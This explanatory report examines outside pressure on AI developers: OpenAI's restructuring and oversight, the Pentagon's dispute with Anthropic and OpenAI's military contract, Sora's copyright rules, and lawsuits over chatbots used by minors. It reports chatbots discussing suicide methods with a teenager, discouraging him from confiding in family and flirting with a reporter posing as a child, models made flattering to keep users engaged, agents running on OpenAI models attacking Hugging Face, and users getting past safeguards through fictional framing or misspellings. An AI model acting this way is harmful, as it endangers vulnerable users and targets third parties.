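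Whether the nonprofit got a good financial deal is harder to judge, because that depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The nonprofit previously held a reported 2 per cent of the subsidiary, plus all profits above the caps. It exchanged both for 26 per cent of the company and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. If the old caps had let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total (an invented figure, because OpenAI has not disclosed the real one), the nonprofit would have received all profit beyond that. Under the new terms, it gets 26 cents of every dollar of profit from the start. Leaving aside the warrant and the old 2 per cent stake, the new terms pay the nonprofit more unless total profits exceed about $1.35 trillion, in which case the old terms would have paid more.

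| Total profit over OpenAI's life (invented) | Nonprofit's share under the old caps | Nonprofit's share at 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit has therefore given up most of what it would have gained if OpenAI became successful enough to transform the economy, the case its founders cared about most. In return, it does better than it would have if OpenAI is merely very profitable. The warrant restores some of the lost gains, but OpenAI has not said how many shares it covers. The warrant also gives the nonprofit a financial reason to want rapid growth, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, although the nonprofit's safety committee is supposed to be able to slow the company down. The memorandum does not guarantee the size of the nonprofit's stake,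 which has since fallen to about 22.5 per cent.

OpenAI sees no conflict between its mission and its commercial success, which *Our structure* describes as advancing together. Altman argued in May 2025 that capped profits made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. His argument answers the worry that a single firm might capture nearly all the wealth from AI. It is a poor answer to the worry that competition will push a developer to release models too early, because more competitors increase that danger. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, was more conciliatory about the attorneys general. He wrote that OpenAI had made several changes as a result of the discussions with them, and that he believed the changes left both the company and the public better off.

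### The first year

To mark the deal's first anniversary, its critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which graded the company on its obligations. They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on nonprofit control but not the intent.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. In July 2026 it added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board only. He and Kolter are the two directors who don't sit on the company's board, and his appointment came seven weeks before the deadline for having two such directors.

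Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Jennings's condition that the nonprofit have at least two directors who don't serve on the company's board. Clause 14 of the California memorandum instead requires that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant someone who was already a director in October 2025, OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the company's board, and appointing Christiano was not enough. The report card and Not For Private Gain both read the clause less strictly. Under either reading, most of the nonprofit's directors still have duties to the company's shareholders as well.

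The critics suggest that OpenAI appointed Christiano to improve its image after its agents attacked Hugging Face that summer. They may be right about the timing, since OpenAI had waited more than ten months. But a company interested only in formal compliance could have chosen someone less likely to cause it trouble. Christiano also has the safety-relevant expertise that Not For Private Gain had recommended for a new director.

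The report card raises greater concern about directors' personal finances. It says that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Some of these facts came out through Musk's lawsuit, and their disclosure may matter more for oversight than the verdict. The memorandum doesn't forbid such deals, and the facts don't show that anyone steered a contract for private gain, but they do show why letting the company's board judge its own members' independence was a weakness.

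Some of the report card's charges go further than the memorandum. It says the Foundation must properly staff and resource the safety committee. That would be sensible, since the committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees, but no clause requires it. The report card also objects that OpenAI removed the word "safety" from its mission statement. Clause 3 protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the passage that Not For Private Gain quoted from the certificate before the deal doesn't contain the word, so the change probably broke no promise to Bonta. The report card also lists four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved, but this happened over about two years, so the new structure can't explain all of the dissolutions.

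Outsiders have little chance of checking how the committee uses its power to halt a release. OpenAI must notify Bonta before it changes the committee's authority, but it doesn't have to tell the public when the committee uses it. People outside the company can't easily tell whether the committee or the managers held back a late model, and they can't tell how closely the committee looked at a model released on time. Not For Private Gain had called for the attorneys general to require OpenAI to record the committee's decisions as it made them, with evidence that it had considered only the mission.

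A veto over releases would also not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. But the committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops its models, and in November 2026 California sued both the Foundation and the company over the attack (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

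## Public backlash over a Pentagon contract and Sora

The attorneys general took more than a year to get their terms from OpenAI, but the company responded to public backlash within days. In March 2026 it announced stricter terms for a military contract three days after announcing the contract, and in October 2025 it had changed the copyright rules for its video app Sora just as quickly. The objectors included users, employees, film studios, actors and the families of dead celebrities. OpenAI didn't need their formal approval, but it needed many of them as customers, staff or business partners.

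### The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic

The military dispute began when the US government pressed a developer to loosen its rules. In summer 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes of military AI tools. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

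The department had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two restrictions, according to its later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It still refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The petition is Anthropic's own account, but the appeals court also found that the company had loosened its terms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon had therefore won most of what it wanted before the dispute became public.

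On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop the last two limits. Hegseth also proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported. Amodei refused on 26 February. Over the next few days President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

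### OpenAI's contract and the reaction

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, hours after the government had blacklisted its competitor Anthropic. The next day, OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the military would not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for making high-stakes automated decisions. It claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. But the contract wording it quoted let the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", much like the term that Anthropic had refused.

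In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, Kahn (2026) reported that Altman spent part of the weekend answering questions on X and admitted that the "optics don't look good". OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* reported that some users cancelled their ChatGPT accounts and moved to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store. Almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal, according to Townhall (2026), but the letter did not ask for particular changes to OpenAI's contract.

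The number of customers OpenAI lost is unclear. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI amends Pentagon deal after backlash over surveillance concerns* (2026) mentioned rising uninstalls of ChatGPT but gave no number. Claude's App Store ranking shows that it was attracting more downloads than other apps, but many of the people who downloaded it may have kept ChatGPT. Someone who deletes an app can also keep paying for a subscription.

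On Monday 2 March OpenAI published two additional clauses. The table compares the wording it quoted in February with the wording it announced in March.

| Subject | February | March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | No change announced |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, "as consistent with" existing law | No intentional use for domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
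| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The department "understands" the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking with such data |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Had to follow surveillance law when handling private information | OpenAI said the department had affirmed that they would not use its services without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No change announced |

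The backlash almost certainly prompted this announcement. Altman conceded that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and he announced the new clauses by reposting a message he had written for staff. OpenAI's official post instead presented the clauses as clarifying principles that the department already shared. If so, the department gave up little by agreeing to them. Users, employees and outside critics all objected over the same few days, so their influence can't be separated, although Altman's decision to address the message to staff suggests that he was worried about them.

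### What the new clauses forbid

The clause on purchased data is an improvement on paper. American agencies have bought people's location and browsing records from data brokers, and those records might not have counted as "private information" under the February wording. When a user of X asked whether the Pentagon could analyse such data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, replied that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cited a declassified intelligence report and letters from Senator Ron Wyden showing that the Pentagon had been doing this for years.

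Lawyers and former officials told The Intercept that the new wording still left a lot of room for surveillance. Agencies that collect foreigners' communications also pick up Americans' messages, which the government regards as lawful and incidental, so a ban on "intentional" surveillance may not cover it. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI said the word would let the department break the rule and then claim that it hadn't meant to. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would regard compiling dossiers on citizens from federal and commercial databases as surveillance. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he may have an interest in criticising OpenAI. His objection is stronger for government databases than for commercial ones, because the new clause expressly mentions the use of purchased data.

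The limit on weapons applies only where the law or the department's own policy requires human control, and the department can change its policy. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limit. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites a dated directive on testing autonomous weapons, but the limit itself depends on whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires", with no date. OpenAI's technical controls are a better argument. It provides the models only through the cloud rather than on devices in the field, keeps its own safety filters and has security-cleared engineers working with the military. It can also end the contract if the department violates the terms. Outsiders can't check how well these safeguards work.

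The March clauses may not be in the binding contract. Axios' sources said on 3 March that nobody had formally signed the revised agreement, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). Mulligan had promised to explain the terms more fully, but then said she had no obligation to share the contract's language. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could settle the matter only by releasing the contract.

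The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, later obtained more than 400 pages on the four companies' deals through a freedom of information lawsuit. They include OpenAI's 27 February agreement, in which the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. The Intercept described no document containing the March clauses. OpenAI told the outlet that its signed agreement reflects its publicly announced red lines, and listed the same three it had published in February, without mentioning purchased data. OpenAI may well have signed the amendment, but the only public evidence of this is the company's own statements.

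The papers also contain a clause calling for models that seldom turn down a request, or have "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found a page that both sides had signed on 6 February, apparently accepting the version with this clause. OpenAI said the clause came from an earlier draft and that the company had rejected it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The clause is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such models, but not that OpenAI agreed to provide them.

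### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under two different laws and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March 2026 and made the block permanent on 27 August. She ruled that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that its wider measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. According to MeriTalk, she also saw a contradiction between calling Anthropic a threat and proposing to force it to supply its technology.

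On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate order that excludes Claude from the department's systems and defence contracts. The two-judge majority noted that restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The department could therefore reasonably fear that a critical system might fail when needed, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported. The majority thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that contractors would have to agree to the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

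Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explained that the two rulings can both stand because the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the petition on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings before.

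The Pentagon had difficulty doing without Claude. It was still using the model in its bombing campaign in Iran weeks after the ban, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. It has since stopped, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Pentagon trucuje. Nedostal plný přístup k AI od Anthropicu, tak se pomstil*, which cites the BBC. The department also signed new agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, which gave it the technology it wanted even though Anthropic kept its last two limits.

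Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), but no court has confirmed that figure. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. In October it also agreed to sell Claude at a discount to federal, state and local agencies, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). Refusing had brought Anthropic new users and public sympathy, which it might have lost by giving in. Those benefits would help explain why a company might refuse even a very powerful customer.

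### Sora's rules on characters and faces

The objections to Sora came largely from the owners of material it used. OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos with sound, on 30 September 2025, along with an app for sharing them. Users needed a living person's permission to put them in a video, but they could use a studio's copyrighted characters unless the studio told OpenAI to exclude them. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported the copyright opt-out plan the day before the launch.

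| Subject | At launch | After the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters | Allowed unless the owner objected | Altman promised owners control closer to an opt-in system |
| Living people | Permission required | Same rule, with a promise of better enforcement |
| Dead public figures | Generally allowed | OpenAI blocked Martin Luther King Jr. and let other estates ask for exclusion |

Altman announced the change in policy on characters on his blog on 3 October. He also proposed sharing revenue with the characters' owners and warned that some unwanted videos would still get through. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, didn't publicly demand action until 6 October, so its statement can't have caused the change. Private complaints are a more likely cause, since Altman wrote that OpenAI had been taking feedback from rights holders. The threat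 of copyright lawsuits would have given those complaints weight even if nobody mentioned it.

The estate of Martin Luther King Jr. more clearly changed OpenAI's conduct. Users had been making demeaning videos of him, and on 16 October OpenAI and the estate jointly announced that the company had paused them at the estate's request. Four days later OpenAI issued a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. Sora had produced videos of Cranston without his permission, which OpenAI's rules already forbade. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards, so Cranston and the union won better enforcement of an existing rule.

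In November 2025 the news site 404 Media showed that users could still get around the safeguards and generate recognisable copyrighted material by misspelling a title or describing it indirectly. These workarounds show why a rule about characters is hard to enforce on a model that has already learned to draw them, but a few successful attempts don't establish how often the filters failed, or whether they failed less often than in the first week.

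### Leverage without authority

Customers and rights holders have leverage that most safety campaigners lack. A ChatGPT user can switch to a competitor in minutes. A studio can sue over a particular character or offer to license it, so OpenAI has something to gain by cooperating and something to fear if it refuses. Someone who worries that a future model will be dangerous usually has no contract whose loss would matter to OpenAI and owns nothing that OpenAI has used.

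This leverage works best where people can see what the company is doing. A studio can open Sora and look for its own characters, but ChatGPT users can't see what happens on a classified network. They could punish OpenAI for announcing a contract, and OpenAI responded with another announcement. Protesters were still outside the Capitol on 6 March, four days later, but they couldn't find out whether the contract now included the promised wording.

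## Lawsuits, press investigations and product tests on chatbots used by minors

Outsiders can examine a consumer chatbot far more easily than a military contract. A researcher can open an account, claim to be 13 and record the replies, and a bereaved parent may find months of conversations on a child's phone. Since 2024, families, journalists and state attorneys general have used such evidence against Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta. All three companies have since changed what minors can do with their chatbots, and Character.AI stopped offering its main product to minors.

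### What the families and states have to prove

Most of the families make product-liability claims, which American courts developed for goods such as cars and medicines. Under strict liability for a design defect, a family has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. It doesn't have to show that the company was careless, as it would in a negligence claim. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In a failure-to-warn claim, a family argues that the company did not tell users or parents about a danger it knew or should have known about.

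State attorneys general rely mainly on consumer-protection law, which lets them sue a company for misleading the public about safety. They often don't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. This is a big advantage, because people who die by suicide have usually had several troubles at once, which makes the cause hard to prove.

Developers' two main defences are that a chatbot is not a product and that the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects what the chatbot writes. Judge Anne Conway considered both in the first case of this kind, which Megan Garcia brought in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died in February 2024. He had formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot.

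According to AEI, Character.AI argued that courts had consistently dismissed claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide, and that its users had a right to receive such speech. Garcia replied that a model's output is "probabilistic computations" rather than speech. She added that the lack of age checks and obscenity filters was a design fault, whatever the legal status of the words, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

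On 21 May 2025 Conway let most of the case go ahead, dismissing only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her order, which treats the app as a product for claims about defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Reason reported that she was "not prepared to hold" that the model's output was speech "at this stage".

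In deciding whether to dismiss the case, Conway did not find that the app had harmed Setzer, or that chatbot output can never be speech. The Dispatch explains that a judge at this stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she got it wrong. Her distinction between the app and its ideas may be hard to apply. For example, if a chatbot tells a boy that it loves him, his family can attribute this to a defect in how the company trained it, while the company can defend it as dialogue.

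Other judges don't have to follow Conway, and OpenAI is still making both arguments. In October 2026 it told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). A month later it asked a judge to dismiss 41 suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, arguing that ChatGPT is a changing online service and that its conversations are protected speech (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026).

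### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play invented or real characters. It is not a frontier AI developer, but it has close ties to Google, which is one. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, worked on chatbots at Google before leaving in 2021. Google rehired both in August 2024 and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal, and Shazeer now helps lead work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). Google says the two companies are entirely separate, according to Futurism. Conway nevertheless let the claim against Google proceed. Garcia's allegation that Google supplied technology and computing infrastructure for the app was enough for Google to face liability as a component maker, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

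| Date | Pressure | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Announces extra protections for minors the same day |
| Autumn 2024 | Journalists find chatbots imitating two dead British teenagers, Brianna Ghey and Molly Russell | Removes them |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Introduces a separate model for under-18s, more filters and a notice after an hour's use |
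| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands information; more families sue | Announces no major change that month |
| October 2025 | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports on a chatbot based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein | Removes it and several others |
| 29 October 2025 | Two senators had proposed a ban on AI companions for minors the day before | Announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |
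| January 2026 | | Agrees in principle, with Google, to settle with several families |
| October 2026 | Kentucky and Pennsylvania have sued | Files for bankruptcy |

In the bureau's investigation, an adult reporter tested the Epstein chatbot by telling it that she was a child, and it continued flirting with her. The chatbot had already logged more than 3,000 conversations (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Character.AI had introduced a model for minors ten months earlier, but such a model protects only users the company knows are minors.

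The October ban went much further than removing individual characters. Until it took effect, Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, and it lowered that limit over the following weeks. They could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company said that fewer than a tenth of its users gave an age under 18, so it may have given up relatively little business, though some minors had presumably lied about their age.

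Outside pressure almost certainly led Character.AI to ban teens from talking to its chatbots, but it is hard to say whose pressure mattered. The company told the BBC that it was responding to "reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts, and parents" (*Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*). Dupré notes in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* that the company's announcement mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, but neither the lawsuits nor any safety research of its own. A company facing trial has good reason not to connect a product change with the suits against it, so their omission tells us little about whether they influenced the decision.

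The chief executive's earlier remarks are better evidence. In August 2025 Karandeep Anand told *Wired* that his six-year-old daughter loved the app and that its disclaimers were clear. Two months later he said that chatbots were not the way to entertain teenagers. He would hardly have made the August remarks if the company had long been planning the ban. Between the two statements came new lawsuits, the FTC's demand, a new California law and the Epstein report.

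The Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up in Russell's memory, credited the ban to sustained pressure from the media and politicians, and thought Character.AI was acting before regulators forced it to. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) linked the ban to legislators and lawsuits. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for Garcia and other families, called it a good first step. But she objected that it left in place the features that make people, including adults, emotionally dependent on the chatbots, and that the company had not considered how suddenly losing a companion might affect a child.

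The settlements came more than two months after the ban, so they can't have prompted it, although the parties may already have been negotiating. Character.AI's legal troubles continued after the settlements. In its bankruptcy filing, the company cited high costs, possible liability from litigation, and its dealings with regulators. It agreed to sell assets to Disney for $20 million, so the ban will last only if whoever runs the service next chooses to keep it or a law requires it.

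### OpenAI

The Raines sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their son for months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also say OpenAI weakened its safeguards before releasing GPT-4o, the model he used, and did not act when its monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages.

| Date | Pressure | What OpenAI did |
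|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | Says it will improve its responses to people in crisis and give parents controls |
| September 2025 | The FTC demands information; Adam's father and Garcia testify in the Senate | Says it will estimate users' ages; launches parental controls on 29 September |
| November 2025 | More families sue | Denies responsibility for Adam's death |
| January 2026 | | Starts to introduce age prediction |
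| June 2026 | Florida sues | Defends its safeguards |
| 18 August 2026 | | Launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue | Says it has already built in protections and will keep improving them |

OpenAI published its first promises on the day the Raines sued, so it must have prepared some of them earlier. The *New York Times* ran a long article on Adam's death the same day, and its reporter had presumably asked OpenAI for comment beforehand. OpenAI also admitted in its post that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, an important concession because the Raines' case is about a conversation that went on for months.

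The family asked the court to order age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, and regular independent audits. OpenAI launched parental controls within five weeks of the suit. It also adopted a form of age checking, although it estimates most users' ages rather than asking everyone for proof. The suit and its publicity very probably determined when the controls came out, but OpenAI may already have been considering them, since parents and child-safety groups had wanted them for some time.

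ChatGPT for Teens combines these measures in one version of the product. OpenAI automatically gives this version to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. This version restricts conversations about suicide, self-harm and sex, and the chatbot may not use romantic language or claim to have feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but they can't read the conversations. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT for Teens with stronger guardrails, parental controls* (2026), OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public while facing several suits over harm to children. The planned share sale may have made the suits more effective, because future shareholders would not want an open-ended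 liability.

OpenAI has conceded much less in court. In November 2025 it replied to the Raines that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use. It also said he had bypassed warnings by pretending to write about a fictional character. The referrals support both sides, because they show that a safeguard was working and that OpenAI's systems had many signs that Adam was in danger.

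Most of the people in the related lawsuits would not have benefited from protections for teenagers. In February 2026 the California courts consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI before one San Francisco judge, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The lawyers' motion described eight of them. Five of the eight concerned deaths, and only two of the people who died were minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The other three were 23, 26 and 48.

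Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) begins with the words "Not so" and a footnote citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls. OpenAI had introduced those controls to answer its critics. Florida used the company's description of them as evidence that it had misled parents.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, using many identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly accuse the company of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They also say that it collected children's data without proper consent and made some models flattering and humanlike to keep users talking. Some say that its safeguards are easy to get around. Nebraska cites,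 among other laws, its law on the design of online services for children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

The states want civil penalties, damages, and orders changing how ChatGPT treats young users. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure those models share human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). That demand has little to do with teenagers' conversations and would burden OpenAI far more than parental controls would, so the company is much more likely to fight it.

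OpenAI responded that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend on average less than 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures come from OpenAI itself, and they don't refute the complaint, since a small number of teenagers could talk to ChatGPT for hours every night and the average could still be below 15 minutes.

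### Meta

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked document containing Meta's internal rules for staff and contractors on what its chatbots could say. The examples of acceptable behaviour included "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and comments on a child's attractiveness.

| Date | Pressure | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2025 | Reuters publishes its report | Says it has removed the passages |
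| 15 August 2025 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry and demands documents | |
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn Meta and other AI companies about harm to children | Says four days later that its chatbots will avoid self-harm, eating disorders and romance with teenagers |
| September 2025 | The FTC demands information | |
| October 2025 | | Announces parental controls for its AI characters |
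| January 2026 | | Says it will suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version is ready |

Reuters very probably caused Meta to delete the passages, because Meta did so after the reporter asked about them. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune that the examples were inaccurate and that the company had since removed them, according to Nolan. By saying it had removed them, Meta confirmed that they had been in the document. Like OpenAI with its exit agreements, Meta could not plausibly deny a text that a journalist already had, and it gave up nothing by deleting a few paragraphs.

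The later changes affected the product itself, and more outsiders had a part in them. Meta made its late-August promise within about two weeks of Reuters' report, Hawley's inquiry and the attorneys general's letter, so their effects can't be separated. The parental controls it announced in October would let parents block their children from talking to all AI characters or particular ones, and see a summary of the topics their children had discussed. Three months later Meta decided to suspend teenagers' access altogether, as Character.AI had done. Meta said the suspension was temporary while it built a better version. That may be true, but the lawsuits it faced over social media and children may also have influenced the decision.

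In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settling claims by nearly every state. The claims did not concern chatbots, but Levy reported that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures, much as Citigroup had offered to do with other banks. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the settlement encouraged attorneys general to sue other technology companies, and they found that the October suits against OpenAI repeated many of the claims against Meta.

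### Regulators and legislators

The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, added to the pressure from families and journalists on 11 September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Google's parent company, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, and how they limit the effects on children. Such an order is not an accusation, and the agency can use it for a general study. But having to describe its safeguards to a regulator gives a company a reason to have some.

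On 13 October Governor Newsom signed a California law on companion chatbots. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, it requires operators to have a procedure for preventing suicidal content and to take steps to limit the sexually explicit material that minors see. In Congress, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin had proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product-liability law to AI systems, removing one of the developers' two main defences. The bill on AI companions for minors followed on 28 October.

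The FTC's orders and Newsom's signing of the law can't explain OpenAI's and Meta's first promises, which the companies made earlier, in August, although California's legislature was already debating the bill. By the time Character.AI announced its ban, all of these pressures were in place. The California law can explain better filters and crisis procedures, but not the ban, because it let companies keep offering companions to minors, which the federal bill would have forbidden. Character.AI can't have planned the change in a day, but it could probably see that legislators were moving towards a ban.

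Families also influenced the legislators. Garcia and Adam's father testified before senators in September 2025, after their lawsuits had made them known, so the suits and the bills were not wholly separate causes.

### Tests of the new protections

An announced safeguard may not work, and only a test will show whether it makes minors safer. The best-known early test came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a watchdog group, in August 2025. When its researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds, ChatGPT typically warned them about risky behaviour but then gave them detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury, according to Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*. CCDH also collected 1,200 replies to 60 prompts and judged 53 per cent of the replies harmful.

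This was before the Raines sued, so it is only a baseline. Three tests published in the following months give some idea of what had changed.

| Published | Tester | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Geoffrey Fowler, *Washington Post* columnist | Tried to get round ChatGPT's new parental controls | Succeeded in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account; an alert about a dangerous conversation took about 24 hours |
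| October 2025 | CCDH | Sent the same 120 prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 | Harmful replies in 43 per cent of cases for GPT-4o and 53 per cent for GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, with a Stanford laboratory | Posed as troubled teenagers with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI | Better replies to explicit mentions of suicide, but missed warning signs in longer conversations |

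Fowler's result is the clearest on age checks, although he tested only one family's set-up. The parental controls were attached to an account, so a child could avoid them by opening another. Age prediction is supposed to close this gap, because it can place a new account in the teenage version even if the user lies about their age. According to Diario TI's *ChatGPT for Teens añade protecciones y herramientas de estudio para menores*, the system considers the general topics of conversation, the hours of use and the age of the account. A new account provides little of this evidence, so the system may be weakest when a teenager has just opened one to escape the controls.

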